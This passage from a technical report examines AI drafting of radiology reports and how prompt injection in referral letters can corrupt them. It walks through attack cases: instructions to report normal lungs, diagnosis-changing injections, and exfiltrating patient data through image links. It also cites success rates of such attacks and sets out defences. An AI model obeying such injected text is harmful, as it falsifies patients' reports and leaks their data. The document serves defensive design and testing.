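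The hospital therefore also needs a completeness check, which confirms that each recorded finding appears in the draft. With both checks in place, the findings in the draft match the fields, but they can still be wrong about the patient if the fields are inaccurate or incomplete.

### Wrong fields and missing fields

Radiologists fill in some fields when they measure a lesion, and image-analysis software fills in others. In *BTReport*, Heras Rivera and Chen (2026) tested a design in which software does all the measuring. For 129 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, the software outlined the tumour on MRI and measured its effects on the surrounding brain. A language model then wrote the findings section from the software's output, without access to the images. The table compares six of the fields with the radiologists' reports.

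| Field | Agreement with the radiologist's report |
|---|---|
| Side of the tumour's centre | 100% |
| Involvement of the brain's outer layer | 80% |
| Compression of the fluid-filled ventricles | 52% |
| Sideways shift of the brain's midline | Average error 1.2 mm |
| Number of lesions | Average error 0.4 |
| Tumour volume | Average error 2.0 cm³ |

A sentence that repeated the ventricle field would pass any check against it but would agree with the radiologist only about half the time. The fields also depend on the software that outlines the tumour. With an older program, the average error in the number of lesions was 1.5 instead of 0.4. Some disagreements may not be measurement errors, because the team used another program to extract the comparison values from the radiologists' reports.

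Errors can also arise when software converts a position in the image into an anatomical location. In *Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results*, Niraula and Stubblefield (2025) ran a detector that marks each abnormality on a chest X-ray with a box in pixel coordinates, then gave its output to GPT-3.5 to write up. In one example, the radiologist had reported fluid around the left lung, but the draft put it in the "right middle lung field". Niraula and Stubblefield attribute the wrong side to image orientation, since an X-ray can be described from the patient's point of view or the viewer's. The height was wrong because the software labelled the middle of the picture "middle", although fluid collects at the base of the lung. This single example shows why a hospital should test how each product derives left and right before relying on its data fields.

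Some findings have no field. Heras Rivera and Chen, for instance, told their models to leave out features of the blood vessels because the software could not derive them from the types of MRI image it used. In an automated comparison, the drafts from their best version contained about 35% of the facts in the radiologists' reports. Missing fields are probably only part of the reason, but if every finding must come from a field, the draft will omit any finding without one. The hospital can add a free-text field for other findings, but that field is safe from the referrer only if the radiologist fills it in, for example by dictation.

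### How referral text reaches the fields

If a model fills the hospital's measurement fields from text, whoever wrote that text can influence what the fields contain. A clinic could therefore affect them through its referral text, even though it can't type into them directly.

Hospitals can already convert radiology reports into structured data on a large scale. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, the model gpt-oss-120B chose among 150 templates and filled in their fields, writing "not mentioned" where the report lacked the information. It converted 96.5% of a hospital's 2.19 million archived reports without human review. In a test on 920 reports, residents left 88.7% of 24,638 fields unchanged. But they left every field unchanged in only 25.6% of the CT reports and 7.6% of the X-ray reports. The system did worst on reports that covered several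 parts of the body, choosing suitable templates for 54.1% of them, compared with 87.7% of reports on a single region.

If a hospital put the clinic's letter through such a system, "left upper lobe", "12 mm" and "growing" would become coded values that look like measurements from a scan. A draft that repeated them would pass the check. The model might also follow the letter's instruction and record the lungs as normal. It could also introduce an error that isn't in the letter, as a model did in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* when it summarised a successful procedure as unsuccessful.

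Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* that software working only with a hospital's internal databases processes trusted data, which lowers the risk of prompt injection. This is too optimistic for radiology because those databases contain referral letters, reports from elsewhere and the hospital's own earlier reports, some of which repeat false histories.

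The origin of a value matters more than where the hospital stores it. Each field therefore needs a provenance record showing whether its value came from a measurement on an image, a radiologist or a text, and from which text. The hospital can then limit the findings section to values from its own images and radiologists. This rule makes the premise much more plausible, but the premise still fails if the provenance is wrong or if software copies a free-text comment into the model's input along with the value.

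### What the check can miss

A simple program can check whether each number, unit and side in a sentence matches the field cited for it. If the fields record an 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, the program would reject "12 mm" and "left". But it would accept "no 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe", which matches every recorded value but denies the finding. It would also accept "suspicious" unless someone had listed that word as needing its own field.

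Comparing the overall meaning of two texts doesn't solve the problem. In the archive study, the model's X-ray fields and the residents' corrected versions had an average similarity of 0.95, where identical texts score 1, even though the residents had changed 16.3% of those fields. A check that accepted anything above 0.9 would probably miss many of these differences.

Software can also convert the draft back into fields and compare them with the originals. Hosokawa, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Findings for Jaw Cysts in Dental Panoramic Radiographs*, built a GPT-4o system that does this. The model wrote findings from a set of fields, filled in the fields again from its own text, and rewrote the findings if the two sets differed. This method could catch the denied nodule if a field records whether a nodule is present. It can't catch changes to anything the fields leave out,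 such as the radiologist's degree of doubt. It can also miss an error if the model fills in the original value even though its text states something different.

A second language model could judge each sentence and would cover more kinds of change, but it would add its own mistakes. GPT-4 was almost useless at recognising manipulated answers in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

For routine findings, the hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by using fixed rules instead of a model to insert the size and lobe into a standard sentence, as the bone density system does with its measurements. The text may be repetitive, but the rules can't add a description, such as "suspicious", that isn't in the data.

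### The chest CT in a grounded system

Suppose the hospital now drafts the chest CT report from structured fields. A model first uses the clinic's letter to fill in a short form, where any field can be marked "unknown". Other software collects the hospital's own values. The whole case is invented, including the date in the table.

| Field | From the letter | From the hospital | Origin of the hospital's value |
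|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | Follow-up of a lung nodule | Not needed | None |
| Lobe and side | Left upper | Right upper | Measurement on the new CT |
| Current size | 12 mm | 8 mm | Measurement on the new CT |
| Earlier size | Unknown | 8 mm | Measurement on the earlier CT |
| Date of earlier scan | Unknown | 9 June 2025 | Image archive |
| Trend | Growing | Unchanged | Calculated from the two sizes |

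The sentence addressed to software has no place in this form, because no field accepts an instruction.

The form must allow "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise, a model that has no date for a required field would have to invent one, and a made-up date looks more trustworthy in a field than in a sentence. FHIR lets an observation without a value include the reason it is missing. By contrast, a template that Nowak and colleagues used for follow-up reports tells the model that it can treat anything in the earlier report as stable if the radiologist's new notes don't mention it. This saves time for a radiologist who writes down only the changes, but a finding the radiologist overlooked can then be reported as stable.

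#### How accurately a model can fill in the letter's fields

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well models extract fixed answers from clinical text. The study tested 14 models on the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, investigation or treatment, with up to 21 questions per patient. Every prompt listed the permitted answers, including "Unknown" for missing or inconclusive information. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, got 95.3% of 1,664 questions right when it wrote its own answer, and 95.7% when software picked the option to which the model gave the highest probability. A program that searched the records for the words in each option got 45.4%.

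An oncologist reviewed the 78 written answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and judged 48 of them to be clinically significant errors, or about 2.9% of all answers. If the same rate applied to each of the six fields in the letter's form, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.971⁶, or about 16%. This estimate is rough because a referral letter is usually much shorter than these records and the questions would be different.

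The models did well on facts that the records usually state outright, such as the side of the tumour. Questions about the order of events were harder, and accuracy on whether the patient had received treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across models. A hospital might therefore trust an extracted tumour side more than an extracted statement that the tumour is growing. In 0.96% of cases, the best model answered one wording of a question correctly but made a clinically significant error on another wording with the same meaning.

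These results may be somewhat inflated, because the team dropped the 12.6% of answers that the oncologist labelled differently the second time, which probably removed some of the hardest questions. The study also can't show whether fixed options improve accuracy, because both methods listed them in the prompt. It did not involve report drafting, and nobody planted false statements or instructions in the records.

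#### Writing the findings

The drafting model receives the hospital's values but not the letter. Each sentence it writes has to cite the fields it uses.

| Sentence in the draft | Fields cited |
|---|---|
| There is an 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. | Finding, lobe, side and size on the new CT |
| It is unchanged since the CT of 9 June 2025. | Both sizes; the date of the earlier study |

Software calculates whether a finding is "unchanged" by subtracting the earlier size from the new one and comparing the difference with a tolerance set by the department. The software could reject any comparison when no earlier study is linked, which would catch the comparisons with non-existent scans that models produced in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*.

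The draft can't describe the left upper lobe as clear unless a radiologist or a program has recorded it as clear, because an empty field shows only that neither recorded a nodule there.

#### Sending the conflict to the radiologist

The letter and the hospital's data differ on the side and size of the nodule. The software shows the radiologist both sets of values with their sources and marks the affected sentences as unconfirmed. The model shouldn't decide which is right, because there are several possible explanations. The clinic may have mistyped the details or attached another patient's letter. There may also be a second nodule in the left lung that the measuring software missed, in which case the letter is the only reason anyone would look for it.

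Such conflicts could be frequent, because faulty requests are common. A request that lacks a detail would not cause a conflict, since the detail becomes "unknown". A department would still have to choose its tolerances carefully, because radiologists would soon start dismissing the warnings if the system reported every difference of a millimetre.

#### What remains of the three failures

| Failure | What the system stops | What can still go wrong |
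|---|---|---|
| The model follows the instruction to report normal lungs | The drafting model never receives the instruction, and a draft without the nodule fails the completeness check | The model that fills in the letter's fields may follow the instruction and falsify them |
| The model repeats the false history | "Left", "12 mm" and "growing" stay out of the findings | They may appear in the history line or influence the impression |
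| The model invents a date | A date without a matching field fails the check | The archive may hold a wrong date, or the check may miss other unsupported wording |

The model that fills in the letter's fields is still open to attack. Hostile text could make it enter "unknown" in every field, so no conflict would appear. The findings would still be correct, but the radiologist would not get the warning about the left lung. The system also can't detect a conflict over "growing" if the hospital has no earlier scan.

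### Impressions and the Bonn pilot

The impression is harder to ground than the findings because it is a judgement about them. No field contains "probably benign", even if the data include every fact behind that judgement. Software can confirm that the impression uses the right size and side, but not that its conclusion follows from the findings. Guidelines encoded as rules can help check some conclusions, such as when to repeat a scan for a nodule of a given size.

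A pilot at University Hospital Bonn suggests that radiologists also find drafted conclusions less reliable than other model-written text. For one week in July 2025, Nowak and colleagues gave 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents, access to DeepSeek-R1 on the hospital's own server, along with ten prompt templates to use when helpful. In a survey afterwards, the radiologists rated each template they had used and reported any critical errors, meaning hallucinations, omissions or wrong statements that could harm a patient if uncorrected.

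| Task | Users | Median quality (0–10) | Users who reported critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating text | 2 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Recommending action from guidelines | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Simplifying reports for patients | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 9 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Putting CT reports into a template | 5 | 8.0 | 1 |
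| Correcting and improving reports | 18 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Writing emails | 5 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Writing a conclusion from findings | 16 | 6.0 | 3 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model was most useful for tasks tied to a source text, such as translating or correcting it. The conclusions it generated received the lowest quality rating and the most reports of critical errors, and two of the three users who reported such errors had seen more than one. But guideline recommendations were rated highly, although they draw on the model's general knowledge. Putting CT reports into a template is closely tied to a source text, yet one of the five users who did this reported a critical error, a slightly higher share than for conclusions.

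These survey results count users rather than drafts, so they are not error rates. They include only errors that a busy radiologist noticed and remembered, and omissions are easy to overlook. No independent panel checked the output, and some of the ratings come from very few people.

The template for conclusions included instructions to rely only on the report text and not to speculate. Users still reported critical errors, so a hospital can't ground a draft just by instructing the model to use only its sources. Because the model received the findings as ordinary text, the pilot doesn't show whether coded findings and an automatic check would have prevented the errors.

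### Drafting with and without structured findings

Very few studies seem to have compared report drafting with and without structured findings. A fair test would run one model twice on the same images and referral letters, with the structured findings included in only one run.

The closest study, by Hosokawa and colleagues, compared two ways of getting GPT-4o to describe 22 jaw cysts. In one, the model reasoned step by step and wrote its findings directly. In the other, it first filled in fields with fixed options, then wrote the findings and checked them by converting them back into those fields. The table shows how many of the 22 descriptions were correct on each point.

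| Point described | Direct writing | Fields and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or light on the X-ray | 22 | 22 |
| Internal structure | 20 | 20 |
| Border | 19 | 19 |
| Damage to tooth roots | 7 | 9 |
| Displacement of teeth | 6 | 8 |
| Relation to nearby structures | 11 | 12 |
| Teeth affected | 3 | 5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper reports a 66.9% relative improvement for affected teeth, but this means two more correct answers out of 22. It also claims that the fields suppress hallucinations, based on examples rather than a count.

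The design can't isolate the effect of structured data, because any benefit could have come from the repeated checks alone. The team had wanted to test the structured fields without those checks, but GPT-4o often refused that prompt on the grounds that it wasn't a doctor. GPT-4o also filled in the fields itself from the image, so they contained no independent measurements.

In one case, fixed options scored lower overall than direct writing, at 0.43 compared with 0.57. A cyst extended across the front of the upper jaw, and the radiologist suspected mild root damage. The field for root damage offered only "no", "mild" and "severe", and the system reported none. Direct writing also missed the damage. Hosokawa and colleagues suggest that the options were too rigid for such a complex lesion. An "uncertain" option might have stopped the system from reporting a suspected finding as absent.

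Heras Rivera and Chen report a larger advantage for measured features. Their best version reached 0.36 on an automated score that combines the accuracy and completeness of the facts in each report, while two existing systems for brain MRI reached 0.20 and 0.10. But this comparison was between different systems rather than the same model with and without the measured features. The prompt also specified which facts to emphasise and described how the hospital's own reports are written, which probably raised the score regardless of the measured features. Neither this study nor the one on jaw cysts gave its models a referral letter, so neither measured how well structured findings protect a draft from false history or injected instructions.

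## Limiting what injected text can do

If a drafting model has to receive free referral text, a hospital can defend against the instruction in the clinic's letter by choosing a model that is less likely to obey it, removing it before the model receives the text, or building the system so that obeying it does little damage.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can train a model to weigh instructions by their source. The operator's prompt ranks above the user's message, and documents rank last. In some training examples these sources conflict, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranking one. Other examples contain legitimate requests, so the model doesn't learn to ignore everything outside the operator's prompt.

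OpenAI creates attacks for this training with GPT-Red, a model built to attack other models. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of its safety tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21% of instructions injected through outside content, down from 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Referral text is outside content of this kind. When attacks came in the user's own message, GPT-5.6 Sol already had a failure rate of only about 0.05%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Because OpenAI used GPT-Red for both training and testing, Astra may do worse against an attacker who works differently.

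The security company Gray Swan supplies outside tests that use attacks collected in its contests, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from them. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Anthropic column comes from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

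| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Not given |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a different score in each column, so the two companies' tests can't have been identical. The table therefore doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5.

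Repeated attempts also make an injection more likely to succeed. Opus 5 failed in 0.2% of single attempts, and at least once in 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 3% (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The lower reported figure suggests that the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios. A malicious clinic could also make repeated attempts, because it can send more than one letter and see from the signed reports which ones worked.

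The setting can matter more than the model. In February 2026 tests reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the newer Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web browser scenarios.

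These tests don't cover report drafting. Gray Swan's attacks try to make a model take a harmful action, such as stealing data, deleting files or transferring money. An attack on a drafting system only has to change a few words in a report the model would write anyway.

Training is unlikely to eliminate prompt injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved, and the blog SuperAlign reports a similar warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A hospital should therefore assume that its model will sometimes follow an injected instruction, however good the published scores are.

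### Marking outside text and reminding the model

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change how it receives the referral text, for example by marking the text as data. Software might insert an unusual character between the words of the letter, and the operator would tell the model in the prompt never to follow instructions in text that contains this character. Microsoft's technique for isolating outside text is called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

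Marking characters inserted throughout a referral letter are harder for an attacker to imitate than labels at its start and end, especially if the software picks a new character each time. But the model still receives the letter and its own instructions as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions injected into the letter anyway.

The operator can also add a safety reminder to the prompt. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 601 cases in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (*Communications Medicine*, September 2026). Of the cases, 100 came from real hospital discharge records. Each of these paired a doctor's recommendation, such as a repeat blood test, with a request to skip it. The other 501 were variants of 50 invented situations.

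The model had to choose one of four actions, two of them unsafe. Some prompts added pressure, for instance by presenting the request as a superior's order. Some also contained a short reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with policy or patient safety. The team used three wordings of the reminder, randomised the order of the answer options and ran each combination ten times, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*. This produced about 10 million answers.

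| Cases | Unsafe choices without a reminder | Unsafe choices with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Invented situations | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Discharge records | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The discharge cases are closer to referrals than the invented ones because they contain text that doctors wrote at work. The reminder cut unsafe choices in the discharge cases by almost half, but about one in four choices were still unsafe. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 19 of the 20 models improved.

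Pressure made much less difference than the reminder. Without a reminder, the models made unsafe choices in 44.4% of the discharge cases when the request came with no pressure, and in 48.6% when it came as an order from a superior. The preprint also gives rates for each kind of pressure across all 601 cases, but these can't be right, because every one is below the overall average.

The study is only indirect evidence about injection because the unsafe request was in the task itself, not in an accompanying document. When Clusmann and colleagues tested a reminder against injected text, it helped one of four models. The reminder in the newer study also steered the models towards answers on the list. A drafting system has no such option unless its template lets the model refer a request to the radiologist.

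Every case contained an unsafe request, so the study can't show whether a reminder also makes models reject reasonable ones. A single test of a reminder could also mislead a hospital. Nordqvist reports that in 80.4% of the sets of ten identical runs, all ten answers were of the same type. In the rest, the type of answer varied, sometimes between safe and harmful.

### Screening and rewriting the letter

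Software can search referral text for instructions and then reject the letter, delete the passage or have another model rewrite the letter without it.

A program can delete invisible characters and discard header fields that the draft doesn't need, neither of which requires judgement. The radiologist can then at least see everything the model received. Recognising an instruction written in ordinary words is much harder.

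*Why Trust Your Agent?* describes a filter that calculates a risk score for each request:

risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keyword score

The similarity score compares the meaning of the text with that of 55 known attack phrases. The anomaly score measures how far the text is from ordinary requests, and the keyword score rises with each category of suspicious words that appears. The filter caps the total at 1, rejects any request that scores 0.70 or more, and logs requests between 0.40 and 0.70 but lets them through.

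An instruction that looks like a doctor's note will tend to score low, because it resembles the rest of the record. For example, if it had a similarity of 0.4, an anomaly score of 0.3 and no keywords, its risk would be 0.365, too low even to be logged. In the study's tests, the filter rejected only 2 of 20 attacks placed in clinical text fields, both generic attempts to override the system. Two others, written as physicians' notes, passed the filter and succeeded against all five models tested.

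A language model can rewrite the text instead of scoring it, but in the MPIB tests rewriting sometimes made the answers more harmful. Published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

### One malicious letter in 100,000

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if malicious letters are rare. Suppose one letter in 100,000 is malicious. The filter flags 95% of malicious letters (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). For every 100,000 letters, this gives on average

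- true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

There are about 1,050 false alarms for each true one, and the chance that a flagged letter is malicious is under 0.1%.

A department that receives 100,000 letters a year would have about four alarms per working day. If someone spent three minutes on each, the work would take 50 hours a year, which many departments could manage. Keeping that person attentive would be harder, because they would see about one malicious letter a year among a thousand false alarms and might dismiss it with the rest.

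Blocking every flagged letter would avoid the manual checks, but about a thousand patients a year would have their examinations delayed or reported without the history. It might be better to withhold a flagged letter from the model but still show it to the radiologist. The model would then draft the report without the letter in about 1% of examinations, but nobody would have to decide whether the letter was malicious.

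A more specific filter would help a great deal. At 99.9% specificity, it would raise about 105 false alarms for each true one. But showing that a filter is this specific takes a large test. The filter in *Why Trust Your Agent?* rejected no legitimate request in 400 report generations. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.75% would still have about a one in 20 chance of rejecting none in 400, yet it would flag 750 of every 100,000 harmless letters.

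The rates in this example are assumptions. The share of malicious letters is the least certain, because the medical attacks described so far were simulations. Specificity could well be below 99% for referral text, because honest referrers also write instructions.

### Limiting what the model can do

The third approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey injected instructions, so the system must tightly restrict what the model can do after it reads outside text.

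*Why Trust Your Agent?* summarises CaMeL, a design that works out the steps of a task from the trusted user's request alone. Outside text can supply values but can't add or change steps. Each value also carries a record of where it may go, and the software blocks any step that would send it elsewhere. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, CaMeL completed most tasks with provable security, though it was somewhat less useful than an unprotected system. Microsoft's FIDES also controls information flow this way, according to PYMNTS.

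A drafting system can be simpler because the model only has to receive one patient's data and return a draft. It doesn't need to sign reports, order scans, send messages or open other patients' records. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends that software check each action against a list of permitted actions, and that a person approve any change to clinical records.

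The hospital can also divide the work, as in the chest CT system with structured data, so that the model that reads the letter returns only fixed fields to the model that writes the draft. Suppose the reading model fills in three:

- side: left, right, both or unknown
- lobe: upper, middle, lower or unknown
- trend: growing, unchanged, shrinking or unknown

There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. An attacker with full control of the reading model could choose any of them, but none would contain an instruction for the second model. The letter could no longer cause the draft to omit the nodule, but it could still cause the draft to report a growing nodule on the left, because that is one of the 64 results.

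### A healthcare workflow before and after a redesign

*Why Trust Your Agent?* measured how much such restrictions help in an application that writes reports on hospital visits. In the original design, one model could access all the data and tools, and the application assembled the prompt on the user's computer. The new design splits the work among four models. One decides which of the others to use, one finds the patient's data, one looks up similar X-rays and one writes the report. The server assembles the prompts, each model can use only the tools on its own list, and a filter screens each request.

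The study used invented patient records, real X-rays and five small, inexpensive models. In 100 of its 500 attacks, a user altered data on its way to the server. These attacks succeeded 59% of the time against the original design. The new design makes them impossible because the prompt no longer contains anything from the user's computer.

The other attacks placed instructions in clinical text fields or in the records that the system retrieves with similar X-rays. The success rate fell from 42% to 25% for attacks in the text fields and from 31% to 10% for attacks in the retrieved records. The attack's aim also made a large difference.

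| Aim of the attack | Success in the original design | Success in the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through a text field | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis, through a retrieved record | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 40.0% | 0% |

The new design was good at stopping attacks that needed something beyond the report itself. It stopped seven attempts to misuse a tool, all of which had worked before. In six of them, the model still tried to use the tool and the software blocked it, so the protection there didn't depend on the model's judgement. No patient record leaked, and the three remaining leaks revealed only technical details, such as the operator's prompt.

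But the restrictions made almost no difference to attacks that changed the diagnosis through a text field. These attacks required no extra access because stating a diagnosis was part of the task. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the new design, 32 changed the reported presence or probability of Covid-19. This result matters most for referral text because an indication is also a free-text field that the model is meant to use.

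The difference between text fields and retrieved records may support using fixed fields. In the new design, the report-writing model received the text fields directly but received the retrieved records only as structured output from another model. The study suggests this may explain the difference, but its logs were not detailed enough to confirm it.

A separate program calculated the probability from the X-ray, but injected text could still change the reported value because the language model copied the number into the report. *Why Trust Your Agent?* proposes, but does not test, having software insert such values after the model has finished and check the rest of the text against them.

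Accuracy did not fall as security improved, and the share of reports that met all the study's criteria rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. The median time per report rose by 5 to 72 seconds, depending on the model and type of report. The cost per report rose by no more than 20% for four of the five models.

The results have several weaknesses. One person, who works for a partner of the company behind the application's software platform, ran and scored the attacks without an independent check. He sorted the attacks by aim only after seeing the results. The 30 attempts to change a diagnosis through a text field used six scenarios, each tried once on each of five models. The study tested the controls together, so most of the improvement can't be attributed to any single control.

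Even so, the results are a reason not to apply the system cards' rates to report drafting. If one letter in 100,000 is malicious and the model follows injected instructions 0.2% of the time, one letter in 50 million will change a report. If the model follows them 73.3% of the time, about one letter in 136,000 will. The first rate comes from the strongest models and the second from small ones, so the rate for a strong drafting model may well fall between them.

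### Why network isolation is not enough

Some hospitals run the language model on their own servers, as in the Bonn pilot, and may also cut those servers off from the internet. This isolation protects confidentiality because injected text can't make the model send patient data to an outside address.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* includes an attack in which the injected text contains an instruction to put a link to an outside image in the report, with patient data in the link's address. In the original design, three of the five models added such a link when the attack came through altered data from the user's computer. Software that opened the report and loaded the image would send the data to whoever controlled the address, but on an isolated network the request would fail.

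Blocking outside connections does not prevent a false report, because the letter, the draft and the signed report all travel by routes that the hospital has approved.

Network isolation also doesn't protect data that leaves in the report. The hospital sends the signed report to the referring clinic, and a model with access to other patients' records could include their details. Giving the model only the current patient's record prevents this.

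A hospital that cuts the connection also can't use models that run only on their developers' servers, and it loses the safeguards that those developers add. VentureBeat reports that these safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working in a web browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. An isolated hospital would have to provide and test its own safeguards.

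## Testing a drafting system before use

A hospital can't learn from published results how often its own drafting system will follow instructions in a referral letter, copy the letter's errors or invent details, so it has to test the system on its own cases. The usual method is to score each draft against a reference, normally the report a radiologist wrote on the same examination. Different scoring methods can rank the same drafts in very different orders.

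### Scores that count shared words

BLEU and ROUGE, two of the oldest scores, count the words and short phrases that a draft shares with its reference. BERTScore converts the words into numbers that reflect their meaning and compares those, so synonyms can still count as matches. *RadEval* (2025) warns that such scores do poorly on radiology reports, because they don't reflect clinical correctness and radiologists can phrase the same finding in many ways.

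A simple version of word overlap is

overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the draft + words in the reference)

Suppose the radiologist's report on the invented chest CT reads "There is an 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, unchanged since the previous CT." A draft that changed only "right" to "left" would share 15 of the 16 words and score 0.94. "Stable 8 mm right upper lobe nodule" is correct but would score 0.52.

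Experiments with altered reports show the same weakness. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) changed reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. BERTScore fell by 6.6% when they reversed a diagnosis by adding or removing a negation, and by 5.3% when they named the wrong level of the spine. It fell further, by 11.5%, when they made superficial changes to the structure, such as adding a standard heading. In *RadSEM* (2026), ROUGE-L identified the better of two reports in only 47% of 599 comparisons, slightly below chance. GREEN, a measure designed for radiology, did so in 98%.

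GREEN is one of several measures that compare findings instead of words. RadGraph (2021) extracts the findings and the relations between them from both reports, but the score based on it weights trivial and dangerous differences equally. GREEN (2024) improved on this by using a language model to count clinically significant errors, which it describes in free text without linking them to particular sentences. RadFact (2024) splits both reports into single statements and checks each against the other report, but it doesn't grade the severity of discrepancies. CRIMSON (2026) added severity and the patient's context but covers only abnormal findings. RadMatch, the newest of these measures, includes normal findings and links every error to the findings concerned.

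### How RadMatch compares two reports

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, divide the comparison into four steps.

1. **Extract the findings.** A language model lists the findings in each report separately. A finding is the smallest statement that could affect the patient's care, such as "small left pleural effusion" or "no pneumothorax". The model records whether it is normal or abnormal, its side, any change over time and any measurements. It also ranks the finding as critical, urgent, notable or routine. An abnormality that needs follow-up is at least notable.
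2. **Match them.** The model pairs findings that describe the same thing, even if the reports disagree about it. A nodule on the wrong side therefore counts as one error, not as a missing nodule plus an invented one. Software checks that every finding is either in a pair or on a list of unmatched findings.
3. **Grade the differences.** RadMatch compares each pair on ten attributes: status (normal or abnormal), location, laterality, extent, severity, appearance, diagnosis, certainty, change over time and measurement. Fixed rules handle status and laterality, the language model handles free-text attributes such as diagnosis, and the two share the work on measurements and changes. A difference is major if it would alter the patient's management.
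4. **Compute the score.** The main score is the number of significant errors, meaning those ranked critical, urgent or notable. An error can be a missing finding, an unsupported abnormal finding or a pair with a major difference. If the two findings in a pair have different ranks, the error takes the higher one.

How serious an omission is depends on the clinical question. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the referrer asked about an embolism, but omitting a routine normal statement that answers no clinical question does no harm.

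RadMatch assumes that the reference is complete. If the radiologist overlooked a nodule, RadMatch counts an error against a draft that reports it but not against one that also overlooks it. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the draft with the findings that a separate vision-language model detects in the image. But that model can misread the image. RadRef also records only whether a draft asserts, denies or doesn't mention each finding, so it would miss the errors in side, size and growth if a draft copied the false history in the clinic's letter.

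### Agreement with radiologists

Corbière and colleagues tested whether RadMatch ranks reports in the same order as radiologists do. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, a τ of 0.40 means that 70% of report pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

| Test set and what radiologists counted | RadMatch | Best earlier measure | Between radiologists |
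|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, chest X-rays: all errors | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, chest X-rays: significant errors | 0.52 | 0.23 | Not given |
| RadPref, chest X-rays: significant errors | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, CT: significant errors | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, CT: all errors | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

RadMatch did better than the earlier measures on every test set. On CT, it agreed with radiologists as closely as they agreed with each other only for significant errors, where their own agreement was low. Radiologists evidently find it easier to agree on whether a report contains an error than on whether the error matters.

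Much of the advantage seems to come from using a strong language model. When the team asked the same model to count the significant errors in one step, it did about as well as with separate steps on most of the test sets, and better on all CT errors (0.66 compared with 0.53). The separate steps are still useful because they leave a record that a radiologist can check.

Three radiologists checked 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but only 75 of the 100 errors it had labeled significant. Seeing RadMatch's decision first may have made them more likely to agree with it. Most of the authors work for the company Raidium and also created the CT test set, so the results need independent confirmation.

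### Five drafts of the same finding

The table gives scores for five invented drafts of the nodule sentence. The last column shows results worked out by hand from RadMatch's published rules, assuming RadMatch would rank the nodule as notable.

| Draft | Fault | Word overlap | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable 8 mm right upper lobe nodule. | None | 0.52 | 0 |
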